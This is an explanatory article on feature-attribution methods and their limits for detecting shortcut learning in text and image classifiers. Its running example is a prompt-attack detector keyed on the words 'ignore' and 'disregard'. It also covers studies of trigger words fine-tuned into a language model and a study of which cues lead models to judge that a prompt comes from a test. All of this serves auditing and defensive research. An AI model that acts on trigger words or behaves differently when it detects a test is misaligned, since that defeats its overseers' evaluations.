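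An empty message would have a logit of −3, so the six words raised the logit by 6. "Ignore" added 5 of that, or 83% of the positive attribution, and each of the other five words added 0.2. Deleting words confirms this. Removing "ignore" lowers the logit to −2 and the probability to 0.12, while removing "please" leaves the probability at 0.94.

For a linear model like this one, the choice of method hardly matters. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, point out that three of the most common methods (gradient times input, integrated gradients and SHAP) all reduce to the same formula:

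(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · wᵢ

The methods come apart in networks with hidden layers, where the effect of one word can depend on the others.

### Methods that use gradients

Unlike training, attribution uses the gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ, which measures how the logit responds to a small change in input feature i while the weights stay fixed. Computing it takes one backward pass through the network, so the auditor needs access to the weights.

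The simplest score is the size of this gradient, |∂f/∂xᵢ|. A word enters a language model as an embedding, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, and each number has its own gradient. Researchers often combine these gradients into a gradient norm, the square root of the sum of their squares. A norm is never negative, so it doesn't show whether a word pushes the output towards "attack" or away from it.

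Gradient times input, xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ, keeps the sign. It also gives a score of zero to any feature whose value is zero, such as a word that doesn't appear. Its scores generally satisfy completeness only if the model is linear.

Both scores use the slope at a single point, and the network's output can be flat there. Suppose a hidden unit outputs the number of times "ignore" appears, up to a maximum of 1. For a message that contains the word twice, the slope is zero, so both scores for "ignore" are zero. Yet removing both occurrences would lower the unit's output from 1 to 0.

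Integrated gradients solves this by averaging the slope along a straight path from the baseline to the input:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input changes from x′ to x. In the example, the count rises from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so its average is 0.5. The score is therefore 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the whole change in the output. In practice, a program approximates the integral with 20 to 300 steps. Gradient times input is the one-step version with a baseline of zero.

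Integrated gradients satisfies completeness for any baseline, but the baseline affects how much credit each feature gets. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with the function f = x₁x₂ at the point where both features equal 1. From a baseline of (0, 0), each feature gets ½. From (1, 0), the second feature gets all the credit, because only it changes along the path. Both answers are valid, since they compare the input with different baselines. For images, the baseline is often all black, so a black pixel always scores zero, even if the network was responding to the darkness.

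The "ignore" example has the same ambiguity. If we replace the empty message with an average one, in which "ignore" has the value 0.1 and each other word 0.5, the scores become 4.5 for "ignore" and 0.1 for each other word. The share for "ignore" rises from 83% to 90%, although the detector hasn't changed.

### Methods that remove features

LIME and Shapley values need only the model's outputs for altered inputs, not its gradients, so an auditor can apply them to a model available only through a website.

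LIME removes random sets of words from the message, records the model's output each time, and fits a simple linear model g to the results. It chooses g to minimise

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + penalty for complexity

Each z is an altered message, and π(z) gives more weight to messages close to the original. The coefficients of g are the attributions. They describe the model's behaviour near this one message, and they depend on what the auditor counts as "near".

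Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. For a classifier, imagine adding the words one at a time in a random order and noting how much the output changes as each word arrives. A word's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

φᵢ = average of [v(earlier words and i) − v(earlier words)]

Here v is the model's output when only those words are present. Suppose a detector adds 4 to the logit only if a message contains both "ignore" and "instructions". The word added second gets the 4, and each word is added second in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 2. Deleting one word at a time would give each word a score of 4, for a total of 8, which is twice the real effect.

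Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the model's output for every subset of features. With d features there are 2ᵈ subsets, so this is usually impractical beyond about 20 features. KernelSHAP, one of the SHAP family of methods, samples subsets and fits a linear model, as LIME does. It weights the subsets so that the fit would give the exact Shapley values if it used all of them.

The auditor must also decide what the model receives in place of an absent feature. The auditor can fill the gap with values from other inputs, regardless of the features that remain, or with values that are likely given those features. The two methods agree only if the features are independent. Under the second, a hospital's mark on an X-ray can get credit even if the network ignores it, because the mark makes other features more likely. The first is therefore safer for finding out what a network uses, but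 it may produce inputs that never occur in reality.

### Attribution inside a larger model

The features can be a language model's internal activations as well as words or pixels. Some developers, for example, detect prompt attacks with a probe, a small classifier trained on these activations. A single activation is hard to interpret because it usually responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is another network that converts the activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero. Ideally, each number corresponds to one concept.

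Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, used an autoencoder with 131,072 such features. If zⱼ is the activation of feature j and wⱼ is its weight in a linear probe, the feature's contribution to the probe's score is

zⱼ · wⱼ

This method again uses gradient times input, applied to the autoencoder's features. Fomin also weights the scores by their stability across datasets, and notes that they measure the features' influence on the probe, not their causal effect on the underlying language model.

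Knowing that a feature contributes a lot to a score does not establish what the feature detects. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports that a small set of internal features explains much of the score of a probe for toxic text, and that two features from the model's first layer carry most of that signal. For a sentiment probe, the most informative feature appeared in 87 of 100 cases, but it responded almost equally to positive and negative text. It seems to have detected that the text was a film review.

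| Method | Score | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | Size of the slope at the input | Weights, one backward pass |
| Gradient times input | Slope multiplied by the feature's value | Weights, one backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | Average slope multiplied by the change from the baseline | Weights, a baseline, 20–300 steps |
| LIME | Coefficient in a local linear model | Outputs for many altered inputs, a measure of closeness |
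| Shapley values | Average change when the feature arrives | Outputs for many subsets, a rule for absent features |
| Activation times weight | Contribution to a linear probe | Internal activations, the probe's weights |

### From one prediction to a whole classifier

One false alarm can't establish that a detector depends on "ignore" in general. To compare messages, researchers convert the scores for each one into shares:

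pᵢ = |attributionᵢ| / sum of all |attributions|

The simplest measure of attribution concentration is the top-k share, the total held by the k highest-scoring features. In the example, the top word holds 83% and the top two hold 87%. Entropy takes every share into account:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Raising e to the power H gives an effective number of features. It would be 6 if the six words had equal shares and 1 if a single word had the entire share. Here H is about 0.72, so the prediction depends on the equivalent of about two words.

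Both measures depend on the length of the message. The top word in a six-word message must hold at least a sixth of the attribution, while in a 600-word document it could hold far less. Taking the top 5% of words instead of a fixed number helps, but in a 20-word message that is still one word. It's best to compare messages of similar length.

To find the words that matter across a corpus, an auditor can average each word's score over all its appearances. Rare words have to be removed first, since an average over one or two appearances is mostly noise. A common word with a low average can still contribute more in total than a less common word with a high one. For example, a word with an average score of 1 in 10,000 messages contributes 10,000 overall, while one with an average of 5 in ten messages contributes 50.

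Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, used these tools to study which cues lead a language model to judge that a prompt comes from a test. They had two models, Phi-3 Mini and the larger Phi-3 Medium, label 300 generated prompts as "Evaluation" or "Deployment". Some prompts looked like benchmark questions, such as a multiple-choice exercise about drawing a heart from a pack of cards. Others put the same question in a realistic setting, such as a developer checking an answer for a tutoring app. The researchers applied integrated gradients to the difference between the logits of the two answers, with 50 steps and an all-zero baseline. They excluded tokens (words or pieces of words) that appeared fewer than three times from the averages.

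In Phi-3 Mini, the top 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the attribution, mostly on multiple-choice markers and terse formatting. In Phi-3 Medium, the top 5% accounted for about 45%. Singh and Chaudhary conclude that larger models rely more on context and less on format. But two models are weak evidence for a trend with size, and many of the test prompts contained formatting cues by design. Because a multiple-choice marker is good evidence of a test in this dataset, relying on it is reasonable.

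Attribution is more useful for explaining mistakes when the auditor separates correct predictions from wrong ones. Suppose "ignore" receives an average of 80% of the attribution in false alarms but only 35% in correctly flagged attacks. The detector is then using other evidence to flag real attacks, so reducing the weight on "ignore" might remove false alarms with little loss of recall. If the figure is 80% in both groups, the same change would probably reduce recall as well. In that case, the auditor should check whether the attacks that the detector misses lack the word.

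False alarms almost always contain some high-scoring word, because the detector flags a harmless message only when something raises its logit. A fairer comparison includes every harmless message that contains "ignore", whether or not the detector flagged it.

### Checking a suspected cue

If an auditor already has a list of likely cues, the next step is to measure how often attribution falls on them. Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, built such a list from the training data. They studied BERT, a language model from 2018, on two tasks. In MNLI, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In FEVER, it decides whether a piece of evidence supports a claim. The researchers scored the link between a word w and a label y with local mutual information:

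LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) · log( p(y|w) / p(y) )

The logarithm is large when the word makes the label much more likely, and the first factor is larger for word-label pairs that occur often. The cue words were the top 5% of words for each label. Many were function words, negations, punctuation marks and numbers.

Du and colleagues then used integrated gradients to score the words in the training examples. On MNLI, the highest-scoring word was a cue word in 25.3% of examples, and at least one of the top three was a cue word in 66.0%. On FEVER, the figures were 10.8% and 31.4%. In one MNLI example, the first sentence gave national savings as 19 and the second gave them as 18. The model predicted that the second sentence followed from the first, although the two contradicted each other. The researchers attribute this error to the number 18.

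The researchers conclude that the models rely heavily on such cues, but the percentages are hard to interpret without a comparison with chance. The cues are common words, which make up much of any sentence, so a word picked at random would often be a cue too. They also applied integrated gradients only to the layers on top of BERT. By that stage, the numbers at each word's position contain information from the whole sentence, so a high score at "not" may partly reflect the words around it.

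For images, the equivalent is to measure how much of a heatmap, a picture of the attributions, falls on the cue. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, did this for single neurons, the individual units of a network. They used Grad-CAM, which combines a convolutional layer's activations with their gradients to make a coarse heatmap. They kept only the hottest area b of each heatmap and compared it with the area m that the cue covers:

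s = average over images of (area of b inside m / area of b)

Their test case was skin cancer. Nearly half of the benign lesions in the training photographs had a coloured patch beside them, and none of the malignant ones did. In a ResNet-18, the neurons' scores ranged from 0 to 0.8. When the researchers disconnected the neurons scoring above 0.7, accuracy on malignant lesions with an added patch rose only from 37% to 40%. Neurons with intermediate scores responded to the patch in some images and to the lesion in others, which may be why disconnecting only the highest-scoring neurons helped so little.

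This score also depends on the size of the cue. A heatmap placed at random would score about 0.3 on a cue that fills 30% of the picture, so the same score can be well above chance for a small patch but near chance for a landscape behind a bird.

### Finding a cue that nobody suspected

An auditor who doesn't know which cues to look for can use a clustering algorithm to group similar heatmaps. The auditor must then look at a few from each group to judge whether it reflects a shortcut or a sound strategy. If 5% of X-rays carry a hospital's mark, an average over all heatmaps will barely show it, but the affected images may form their own group with a hot spot in the same corner. Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) used this method to find classifiers that reached correct answers by relying on irrelevant cues.

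That judgement fails if people can't see the cue. Networks can often infer a patient's sex from a chest X-ray or a brain scan, and a heatmap doesn't show how. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) presents OSCAR, a method that handles this case by comparing three networks. The first is the network under audit. The second was trained on the same task, using data in which the label and the suspected attribute, such as sex, were balanced. The third was trained to predict the attribute. If the audited network uses sex as a shortcut, it should give importance to the same regions as the network that predicts sex.

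For each network, OSCAR divides every heatmap into regions, ranks the regions by average attribution, and takes each region's median rank over all test images. It then removes whatever the balanced network's ranking can explain from the rankings of the audited network and the attribute network, and correlates what is left. This partial correlation is close to 1 if the audited and attribute networks rank the same regions higher or lower than the balanced network's ranking would predict.

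The researchers tested OSCAR on hair colour and gender in photographs of faces, fluid around the lungs and sex in chest X-rays, and Alzheimer's disease and sex in brain scans. For the faces and X-rays, only 50 of the audited network's 10,000 training images were exceptions to the link between label and attribute. Partial correlations across the three datasets ranged from 0.76 to 0.97. As the researchers raised the share of exceptions from 10% to 40%, the correlation fell below zero for faces and towards zero for X-rays.

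A probe would not have shown this difference. A probe predicted gender from the network's activations with an AUC of 0.982 for the audited face network, a ResNet-50, and 0.972 for the balanced network. Both networks contained the information, but the balanced one had much higher worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of label and attribute that the network classifies least accurately.

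Achara and colleagues also turned down the regions linked to gender and turned up those linked to hair colour. Worst-group accuracy for the ResNet-50 rose from 21% to 75%, while shuffled versions of the map left it at 21% on average. This is good evidence that the highlighted regions mattered to the decisions. The same method made little difference on X-rays, where worst-group accuracy rose from 26% to 30% in one network and fell from 35% to 33% in another. The cue in the X-rays seems to be spread across the image.

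OSCAR can find an invisible cue, but someone must first suspect the attribute and label the images for it. The images must also be aligned so that each region shows the same part of the body. High correlations call for some caution because Grad-CAM heatmaps are coarser than OSCAR's grid, so neighbouring squares have similar values and provide fewer independent comparisons than their number suggests.

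### Image or text?

A model that takes both an image and a text can ignore one of them. Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Modality Decides?*, introduced counterfactual modality attribution to measure this. Generative models propose edits to the image and the text until the classifier changes its answer. The method then compares four combinations of the original and edited inputs. Let v be the log-odds of the original answer, with the named parts in their original form and the rest edited:

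image = v(image) − v(neither)

text = v(text) − v(neither)

interaction = v(both) − v(image) − v(text) + v(neither)

Suppose the log-odds are 4 for the original pair, 2 with only the original image, −1 with only the original text, and −2 with both edited. The image then contributes 4, the text 1 and the interaction 1, or 67%, 17% and 17% of the total. The edits can also help identify the shortcut. If removing a small mark from the image changes the answer, the mark is a likely candidate.

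Hasić and colleagues planted a hospital's mark on chest X-rays as a cue for "abnormal". In studies without the mark, the classifier relied mainly on the written report, which received 72% of the attribution, compared with 19% for the image. When the classifier followed the mark against the other evidence, the image received 78%.

A large share for one source isn't necessarily a fault. The researchers also tested a commercial model, Qwen3.8 Omni Flash, on 47 dermatology cases. The text's share was 30% for the shortest case descriptions and 53% for the longest. This increase is reasonable if longer descriptions contain more information. The method therefore flags a prediction for review only if its mix of image, text and interaction is unusual for that classifier.

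This rule can overlook a common shortcut. If most predictions relied on a hospital's mark, relying on it would look normal. The experiment favoured the method because only four examples of each kind of planted cue were among the 100 or 200 inputs that defined "normal". Each input takes 45 to 71 seconds on one graphics processor, so the method suits occasional audits better than live traffic.

### Watching attribution during training

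Attribution can also show when a classifier starts to rely on a cue. Du and colleagues compared each training example's attributions after one pass through the training data with those of the finished model. They treated a close match as a sign of a shortcut, because their models learned the cue words early.

Dhayalkar (2026), in *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, trained two small language models, DistilBERT and MiniLM, on two text classification tasks. After every epoch, Dhayalkar measured attributions on the same 500 validation examples, using gradient times input. Drift is 1 minus the rank correlation between an example's attribution shares in one epoch and the next, so it is 0 if the words keep the same order. The "stabilisation point" is the first epoch at which drift, averaged over that epoch and the next, is no higher than the median drift of the whole run.

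Every run stabilised at epoch 3, but the definition of stabilisation makes this almost inevitable. Training lasted five epochs, so there were only four drift values, for epochs 2 to 5. If they fall steadily, their median is the average of the values for epochs 3 and 4. That is also the two-epoch average starting at epoch 3, so the rule picks epoch 3 whatever the model has learned.

In a second experiment, which is more informative about shortcuts, Dhayalkar added an artificial word to 80% of the training examples to indicate their label, and tracked the word's share of the attribution. The share peaked around epoch 3, while accuracy on validation examples without the word stayed fairly high. The best accuracies on those examples were 1.3 to 4.4 percentage points lower than in runs without the artificial word. But a developer who doesn't know about a cue has no such runs to compare with, and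 an accuracy of 90% on its own would not raise suspicion.

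## When do attribution scores miss a shortcut?

An attribution method returns scores for any prediction, even if they don't reflect how the classifier made it. Methods can also contradict each other. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues scored one sentence from a film review with four methods. The gradient norm gave the word "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, gradient times input and LIME both gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients gave it a middling one. A developer who suspected that the model relied on names couldn't tell from these scores whether it did.

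A fair test of attribution scores needs a classifier that relies on a cue the tester already knows. Choosing the scores that look most sensible doesn't help, because a classifier with a shortcut relies on features that don't seem sensible to a person.

### Planting a cue

Bastings and colleagues planted the cue themselves in three collections of English text: single sentences from film reviews, whole film reviews about ten times as long, and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They enlarged each collection by 20% by copying existing texts and inserting made-up words that appeared nowhere else. These words alone determined the label of each copy.

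In the simplest version of the artificial shortcut, one made-up word meant label 0 and another meant label 1. In a harder version, those words determined the label only if a third made-up word was also present. In the last version, both words appeared and the label depended on which came first. Real shortcuts can be just as complicated. BERT models trained on film reviews have learned to use ratings such as "3 out of 10", in which no single word indicates the label.

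The researchers trained two kinds of network on each enlarged collection: BERT and an LSTM, an older design that processes a text word by word. To confirm that the networks used the cue, they tested them on new texts that all contained it. Every network was at least 99.7% accurate. Networks trained on the original collections scored 50% on the same texts, so the rest of the text was no help. Accuracy on the ordinary test sets fell by an average of at most 0.6 percentage points, so those tests would not have revealed the cue.

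To score an attribution method, they counted how many of the planted words it ranked at the top:

precision = (planted words among the k highest-scoring words) / k

Here k is the number of planted words in the cue, either one or two. This precision describes the attribution method, not the classifier. The ranges below cover all three collections.

| Method | BERT, one word | BERT, two words | LSTM, one word | LSTM, two words |
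|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 | 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 |
| Integrated gradients, all-zero baseline | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.67–0.95 |
| Integrated gradients, placeholder-word baseline | 0.69–0.99 | 0.47–0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71–0.87 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 |

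For BERT, the gradient norm was the crudest method but did best, beating integrated gradients by a wide margin even though its scores have no sign. For the LSTM, the order was nearly reversed, and the gradient norm usually found only one word of a two-word cue. In the Wikipedia comments, a developer would have had to check 26 words on average to find both parts of a context-dependent cue, compared with two for BERT. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's gradients are less noisy because of its residual connections, which carry information past a layer unchanged.

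Averaging a word's gradients instead of taking their norm cut the precision for BERT to between 0.34 and 0.46, presumably because positive and negative values cancel. All these figures come from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

### Why later tests disagree

Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, fine-tuned a small Llama language model to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt, then measured what share of the attribution fell on that word. The share was 1.00 for deleting one word at a time, 0.67 for Shapley values estimated by sampling, 0.37 for LIME, 0.14 for KernelSHAP and 0.04 for integrated gradients. They point out that the intermediate points used by integrated gradients don't correspond to any real word.

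No method scored above 0.08 on a second version of the model, which responded to the trigger less reliably. A good attribution method shouldn't highlight a trigger that the model often doesn't respond to, so the low scores may be due to the model as much as the methods.

Four attribution methods did far better in Delaunay's *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (November 2026), an audit of language models that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. Delaunay gave the models routine hospital notes and told them to classify a note as an emergency if it contained a code word such as "velvet". In all 22 tests with one code word, single-word deletion, LIME, KernelSHAP and a version of KernelSHAP that uses log-odds each ranked that word first.

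Part of the difference comes from the scoring, because a word can rank first with only 37% of the attribution. But Delaunay also measured shares of the positive scores, and KernelSHAP gave the code word 0.87. Lee and colleagues blame the poor results of LIME and KernelSHAP on fitting a linear model to a nonlinear one. That explanation seems incomplete, because a linear model can represent a rule that depends only on whether one word is present. The number of altered inputs may matter more. Delaunay used up to 512 for each short note, and when Bastings and colleagues raised the number for LIME from 100 to 1,000, its precision on one BERT task rose from 0.67 to 0.98.

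The audit was also an easier test of shortcut detection because its prompts stated the rule outright, whereas models learn shortcuts in training. It included no gradient methods, and it scored only the cases where the model followed the rule, so it left out weak or partial reliance.

Attribution scores are sometimes wrong because of the software that computes them. Lee and colleagues tested a popular library's version of DeepLIFT, another attribution method, on a hand-built network with some irrelevant inputs. It wrongly gave those inputs large scores, and its average error was 62.9. The error fell to zero when they set it up as the method's original paper recommends.

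### When nobody suspects the cue

In all of these tests, the researchers knew which words to look for. A developer auditing a real classifier often doesn't, and has to notice the cue while looking through many heatmaps.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) pasted every photographed bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The network they trained on these images classified the backgrounds alone with 97% accuracy. They tried 15 attribution methods, and the heatmaps put weight on the background.

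They then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. The participants saw images, predictions and heatmaps, and rated whether they would recommend each model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). With plain gradients and with SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients over noisy copies of an image), the median rating was 2 for a model that relied on backgrounds and 4 for a sound model. With integrated gradients, it was 3 for both. Most participants noticed that the faulty model's heatmaps highlighted the wrong part of the image, but some recommended it anyway.

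In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether post hoc explanations can reveal a shortcut when the developer doesn't know the cue and may have no images that contain it. They used hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a model as faulty if adding the cue to other images switched more than 85% of its answers to that class, and as sound if it switched less than 10%.

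The study compared heatmaps using a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. On images with the tag, the faulty models' heatmaps scored 0.47 to 0.88 against an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, so the methods can pick up a visible cue. But heatmaps from the sound models, which ignored the tag, scored 0.41 to 0.81. With plain gradients on the dog photographs, the sound model scored 0.76 and the faulty one 0.71. A heatmap that highlights the tag is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it.

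On images without the tag, the faulty and sound models' heatmaps differed, with a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42 for three of the four methods. But a developer has no sound model to compare with, and nothing in the image points to a tag. The blurred background was even harder to detect, and no method revealed it reliably even when the researchers knew what they were looking for.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate dog-breed classifiers. Some participants knew that the models might rely on spurious cues, and the rest did not. These are the median ratings for the faulty model:

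| What participants saw | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 3 | 2 |

Only people who were warned and saw concept scores rejected the faulty model. Heatmaps made people less enthusiastic about it but didn't lead them to reject it. The concept scores came from TCAV, which measures how strongly a model responds to a concept the user has chosen in advance, such as stripes, so someone must already suspect the cue. The warning also lowered the median rating of a sound model from 4 to 3 among people who saw only predictions.

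### When the cue is missing from the input

A classifier can also make a mistake because a cue is absent. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, added a red square to training images of sheep but not to those of cows. The network learned to rely on the square and often classified sheep without one as cows. A Grad-CAM heatmap for one of these mistakes highlighted mainly the sheep, because the square that would have changed the answer wasn't in the picture.

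A toy version of the network shows how this happens. Suppose its logit for "sheep" is

z = −3 + 6 × square + 1 × wool

For a sheep without the square, z is −2, so the network classifies it as a cow with a probability of 0.88. If the baseline is a blank image, wool gets a score of 1 and the square gets (0 − 0) × 6 = 0. The only nonzero score supports the right answer. The −3 that causes the mistake is part of the baseline's logit, which attribution doesn't divide among the features.

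A different baseline can reveal a missing cue. If half of the training images have the square, an average training image has a value of 0.5 for it. Against that baseline, an absent square scores (0 − 0.5) × 6 = −3. Grad-CAM has no baseline to change. Gradient times input has a similar problem, because it always gives absent features a score of zero. Lee and colleagues built a network for which zero was an informative value, as a heart rate of zero would be. On that network, gradient times input had a mean squared error of 11.9, and integrated gradients had none.

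Bacha and George's own solution is to look for the cue in the training images. They compare the gradients that two images produce during training:

similarity = cos(∇L(test image), ∇L(training image))

L is the loss, and the gradients are with respect to the network's weights. A high similarity means a training step on the second image would also reduce the loss on the first. For the misclassified sheep, the training images with the highest similarity were sheep with red squares. The researchers then calculated which pixels in those images affected the similarity most, and many were in the square. These images show the cue, but someone still has to look at them and recognise it.

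Attribution to internal features also works less well when text is removed than when it is added. Xie and Al-Moubayed tested this on GPT-2 Small, an early language model, using 100 pairs of sentences that differed by one edit. When the edit added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, attribution scores picked out the features whose activation had changed, with an AUC of 0.79. When the edit removed the only emotional word from a sentence, the AUC was 0.52, barely better than chance.

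### Cues that hide each other

Suppose a prompt-attack detector adds 4 to the logit if a message contains "ignore" or "disregard", and nothing more if it contains both. In a message with both words, deleting either one leaves the logit unchanged, so each gets a deletion score of zero. An auditor who tests the words one at a time could conclude that neither matters, although together they determine the classification.

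Shapley values avoid this mistake. Whichever word is added first contributes 4 and the other contributes nothing, so each gets an average of 2. But "ignore" and "instructions", which counted only together in an earlier example, also got 2 each. An auditor can tell the two rules apart by calculating the interaction between the words, which is their joint effect minus the sum of their separate effects.

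| Rule | Deletion scores | Shapley values | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either word is enough | 0 and 0 | 2 and 2 | −4 |
| Both words are necessary | 4 and 4 | 2 and 2 | +4 |

Delaunay also tested redundant code words. When either of two words was enough, precision fell to 0.71 for single-word deletion and 0.89 for LIME. With three such words, precision was 0.64 for deletion and 0.57 for LIME, compared with 0.41 for a random ranking. KernelSHAP found every code word in both tests.

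Recovering the rule itself was harder, and success depended on whether the scores used probabilities or log-odds. Removing one of two redundant findings from a medical note might lower the log-odds of an emergency from 4.5 to 2.8, but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. For rules that any one word could satisfy, Delaunay's interaction scores identified 82% of the two-word rules and 57% of the three-word rules using probabilities, compared with 100% and 89% using log-odds. Probabilities worked slightly better for rules that required both words.

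Features that cancel each other can also disappear from the scores. A normal temperature suggests a lower risk, unless the patient has just taken a drug that reduces fever. Lee and colleagues built a network in which one feature cancelled another by pushing a hidden unit to zero. The gradient there was also zero, so gradient methods gave both features a score of zero. Sampled Shapley values were more accurate, with an error of 0.055 compared with 0.175. In trained networks the gradient methods did better, possibly because these networks spread the cancellation over many units.

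### Length, format and word order

Word-level attribution scores can miss a cue that belongs to the whole message, such as its length. Suppose a detector has learned that attacks tend to be long, and adds 0.05 to the logit for every word. In a 100-word message, length contributes 5 to the logit, but each word gets only 1% of the attribution. The effective number of features would be 100, so the decision would seem to draw on many cues even though it depends only on length.

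In the test where the label depended on which of two made-up words came first, the gradient norm found both words in BERT almost every time. But the same two words are highlighted whichever comes first, so a developer could see that they mattered without learning that their order decided the label. Bastings and colleagues left out more abstract cues, such as grammatical patterns, because a person would struggle to spot one in a dozen highlighted words. Lee and colleagues also used only trigger words in their text tests, as did Delaunay.

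Models do learn abstract cues, such as word overlap between sentences. Delaunay tested five models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose reliance on this cue. One pair is "The lawyer behind the judge slept" and "The judge slept", where the second sentence appears intact inside the first but doesn't follow from it. The smallest model was right on 66% of the pairs, with an average confidence of 88%, and most of its mistakes were on pairs of this kind. The larger models scored between 89% and 94%. If attribution highlighted "judge" and "slept", the model would seem to have read the sentence properly, even if it had relied on the overlap.

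Attribution scores can reveal some format shortcuts and miss others. Multiple-choice markers are tokens, so they can receive high scores, as they did in Phi-3 Mini. A layout of short lines or a fixed order of sections has no token of its own to score.

### When methods disagree, and when they agree

An auditor of a real classifier has no planted cue to check against, so they may run several attribution methods and see whether they agree. *Behind the [MASK]* (Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde, 2026) did this for a BERT model that detects dementia from transcripts of people describing a picture. According to integrated gradients, the words that pushed the model most strongly towards predicting dementia included "reach", "something" and "cookies". The picture shows cookies, so mentioning them is weak evidence of dementia.

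The researchers took the ten most positive and ten most negative words from integrated gradients and rescored them with a version of SHAP. The two methods agreed on the direction of 11 of the 20 words, about what chance would give, and the rank correlation was 0.36. The comparison is slightly uneven because the integrated gradients scores were averages over five training runs and the SHAP scores came from one.

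Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde also hid the words that integrated gradients linked to dementia and then restored them. Restoring them should raise the predicted probability of dementia, but restoring the top half lowered it by 0.09. In an ordinary BERT classifier trained on the same transcripts, doing the same raised it by 0.12. The two models had similar accuracy (83% and 81%), so accuracy did not indicate whether the attribution scores could be trusted.

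Agreement between attribution methods isn't reliable evidence either. Xie and Al-Moubayed trained probes to predict whether a film review was positive, using sparse autoencoder features from GPT-2 Small. They changed the activation of 116 of these features, one at a time, and measured how far each change shifted GPT-2's preference between "wonderful" and "awful" as the next word. For a probe with a hidden layer, the importance rankings from SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80. But SHAP's correlation with the size of the measured effects was only 0.28 for this probe and 0.26 for a linear one. SHAP did not significantly predict the direction of the effects for either probe, whereas the linear probe's weights by themselves did, with a correlation of 0.41.

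These figures may understate how well SHAP works. The scores explain the probe, but the experiment measured GPT-2's own output, which may depend on different features. The measurement was also imperfect, since GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction only 77% of the time when the researchers removed an emotional word.

### What attribution is still good for

Attribution is most useful for checking a visible cue the auditor already suspects. Adebayo and colleagues advise calculating the scores on inputs that contain the cue, for the class it indicates. A heatmap can also highlight a cue such as a tag when the model doesn't rely on the shortcut, so it helps to run the same check on a model trained without the cue.

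The auditor can also test the method before relying on it, by planting a cue in a copy of the training data, training a network on that copy, and checking whether the method finds the cue. The planted cue and the network should resemble the real ones, because a method that finds single words in BERT may miss pairs of words in an LSTM.

Attribution is also a quick way to find possible shortcuts. In Delaunay's audit, a SHAP explanation with 512 altered inputs took 1.3 to 3.2 seconds on the faster models. If "cookies" ranks near the top for a dementia detector, the developer can test whether the detector depends on that word by changing the input or the training data. If no highly ranked word looks suspicious, the classifier may still depend on a cue that is absent, redundant or spread across the whole text.

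## How can reliance on a feature be proved?

Attribution can suggest, but not prove, that a dementia detector relies on the word "cookies". A correlation between the word and dementia in the training transcripts doesn't prove it either, because networks don't use every pattern in their data. To prove reliance, the developer has to test how the detector's answers change when the cue changes but everything that should affect the answer stays the same.

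### Patterns in the data

Researchers have studied this gap most closely in natural language inference, the task in MNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise). SNLI, a collection of 570,000 such pairs, used photo captions as premises, and paid workers wrote hypotheses to fit each label. Their habits left patterns in the wording, known as annotation artefacts. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) cites some early examples. Workers often used "no", "sleeping" and "cat" in hypotheses that contradicted the premise, and "instrument" and "touching" in ones that followed from it.

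These habits make the label partly predictable from the hypothesis alone, which shouldn't be possible. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) trained RoBERTa, a stronger successor to BERT, on SNLI without the premises. It got 70% of the test pairs right, compared with about a third for guessing and 91% for RoBERTa with both sentences.

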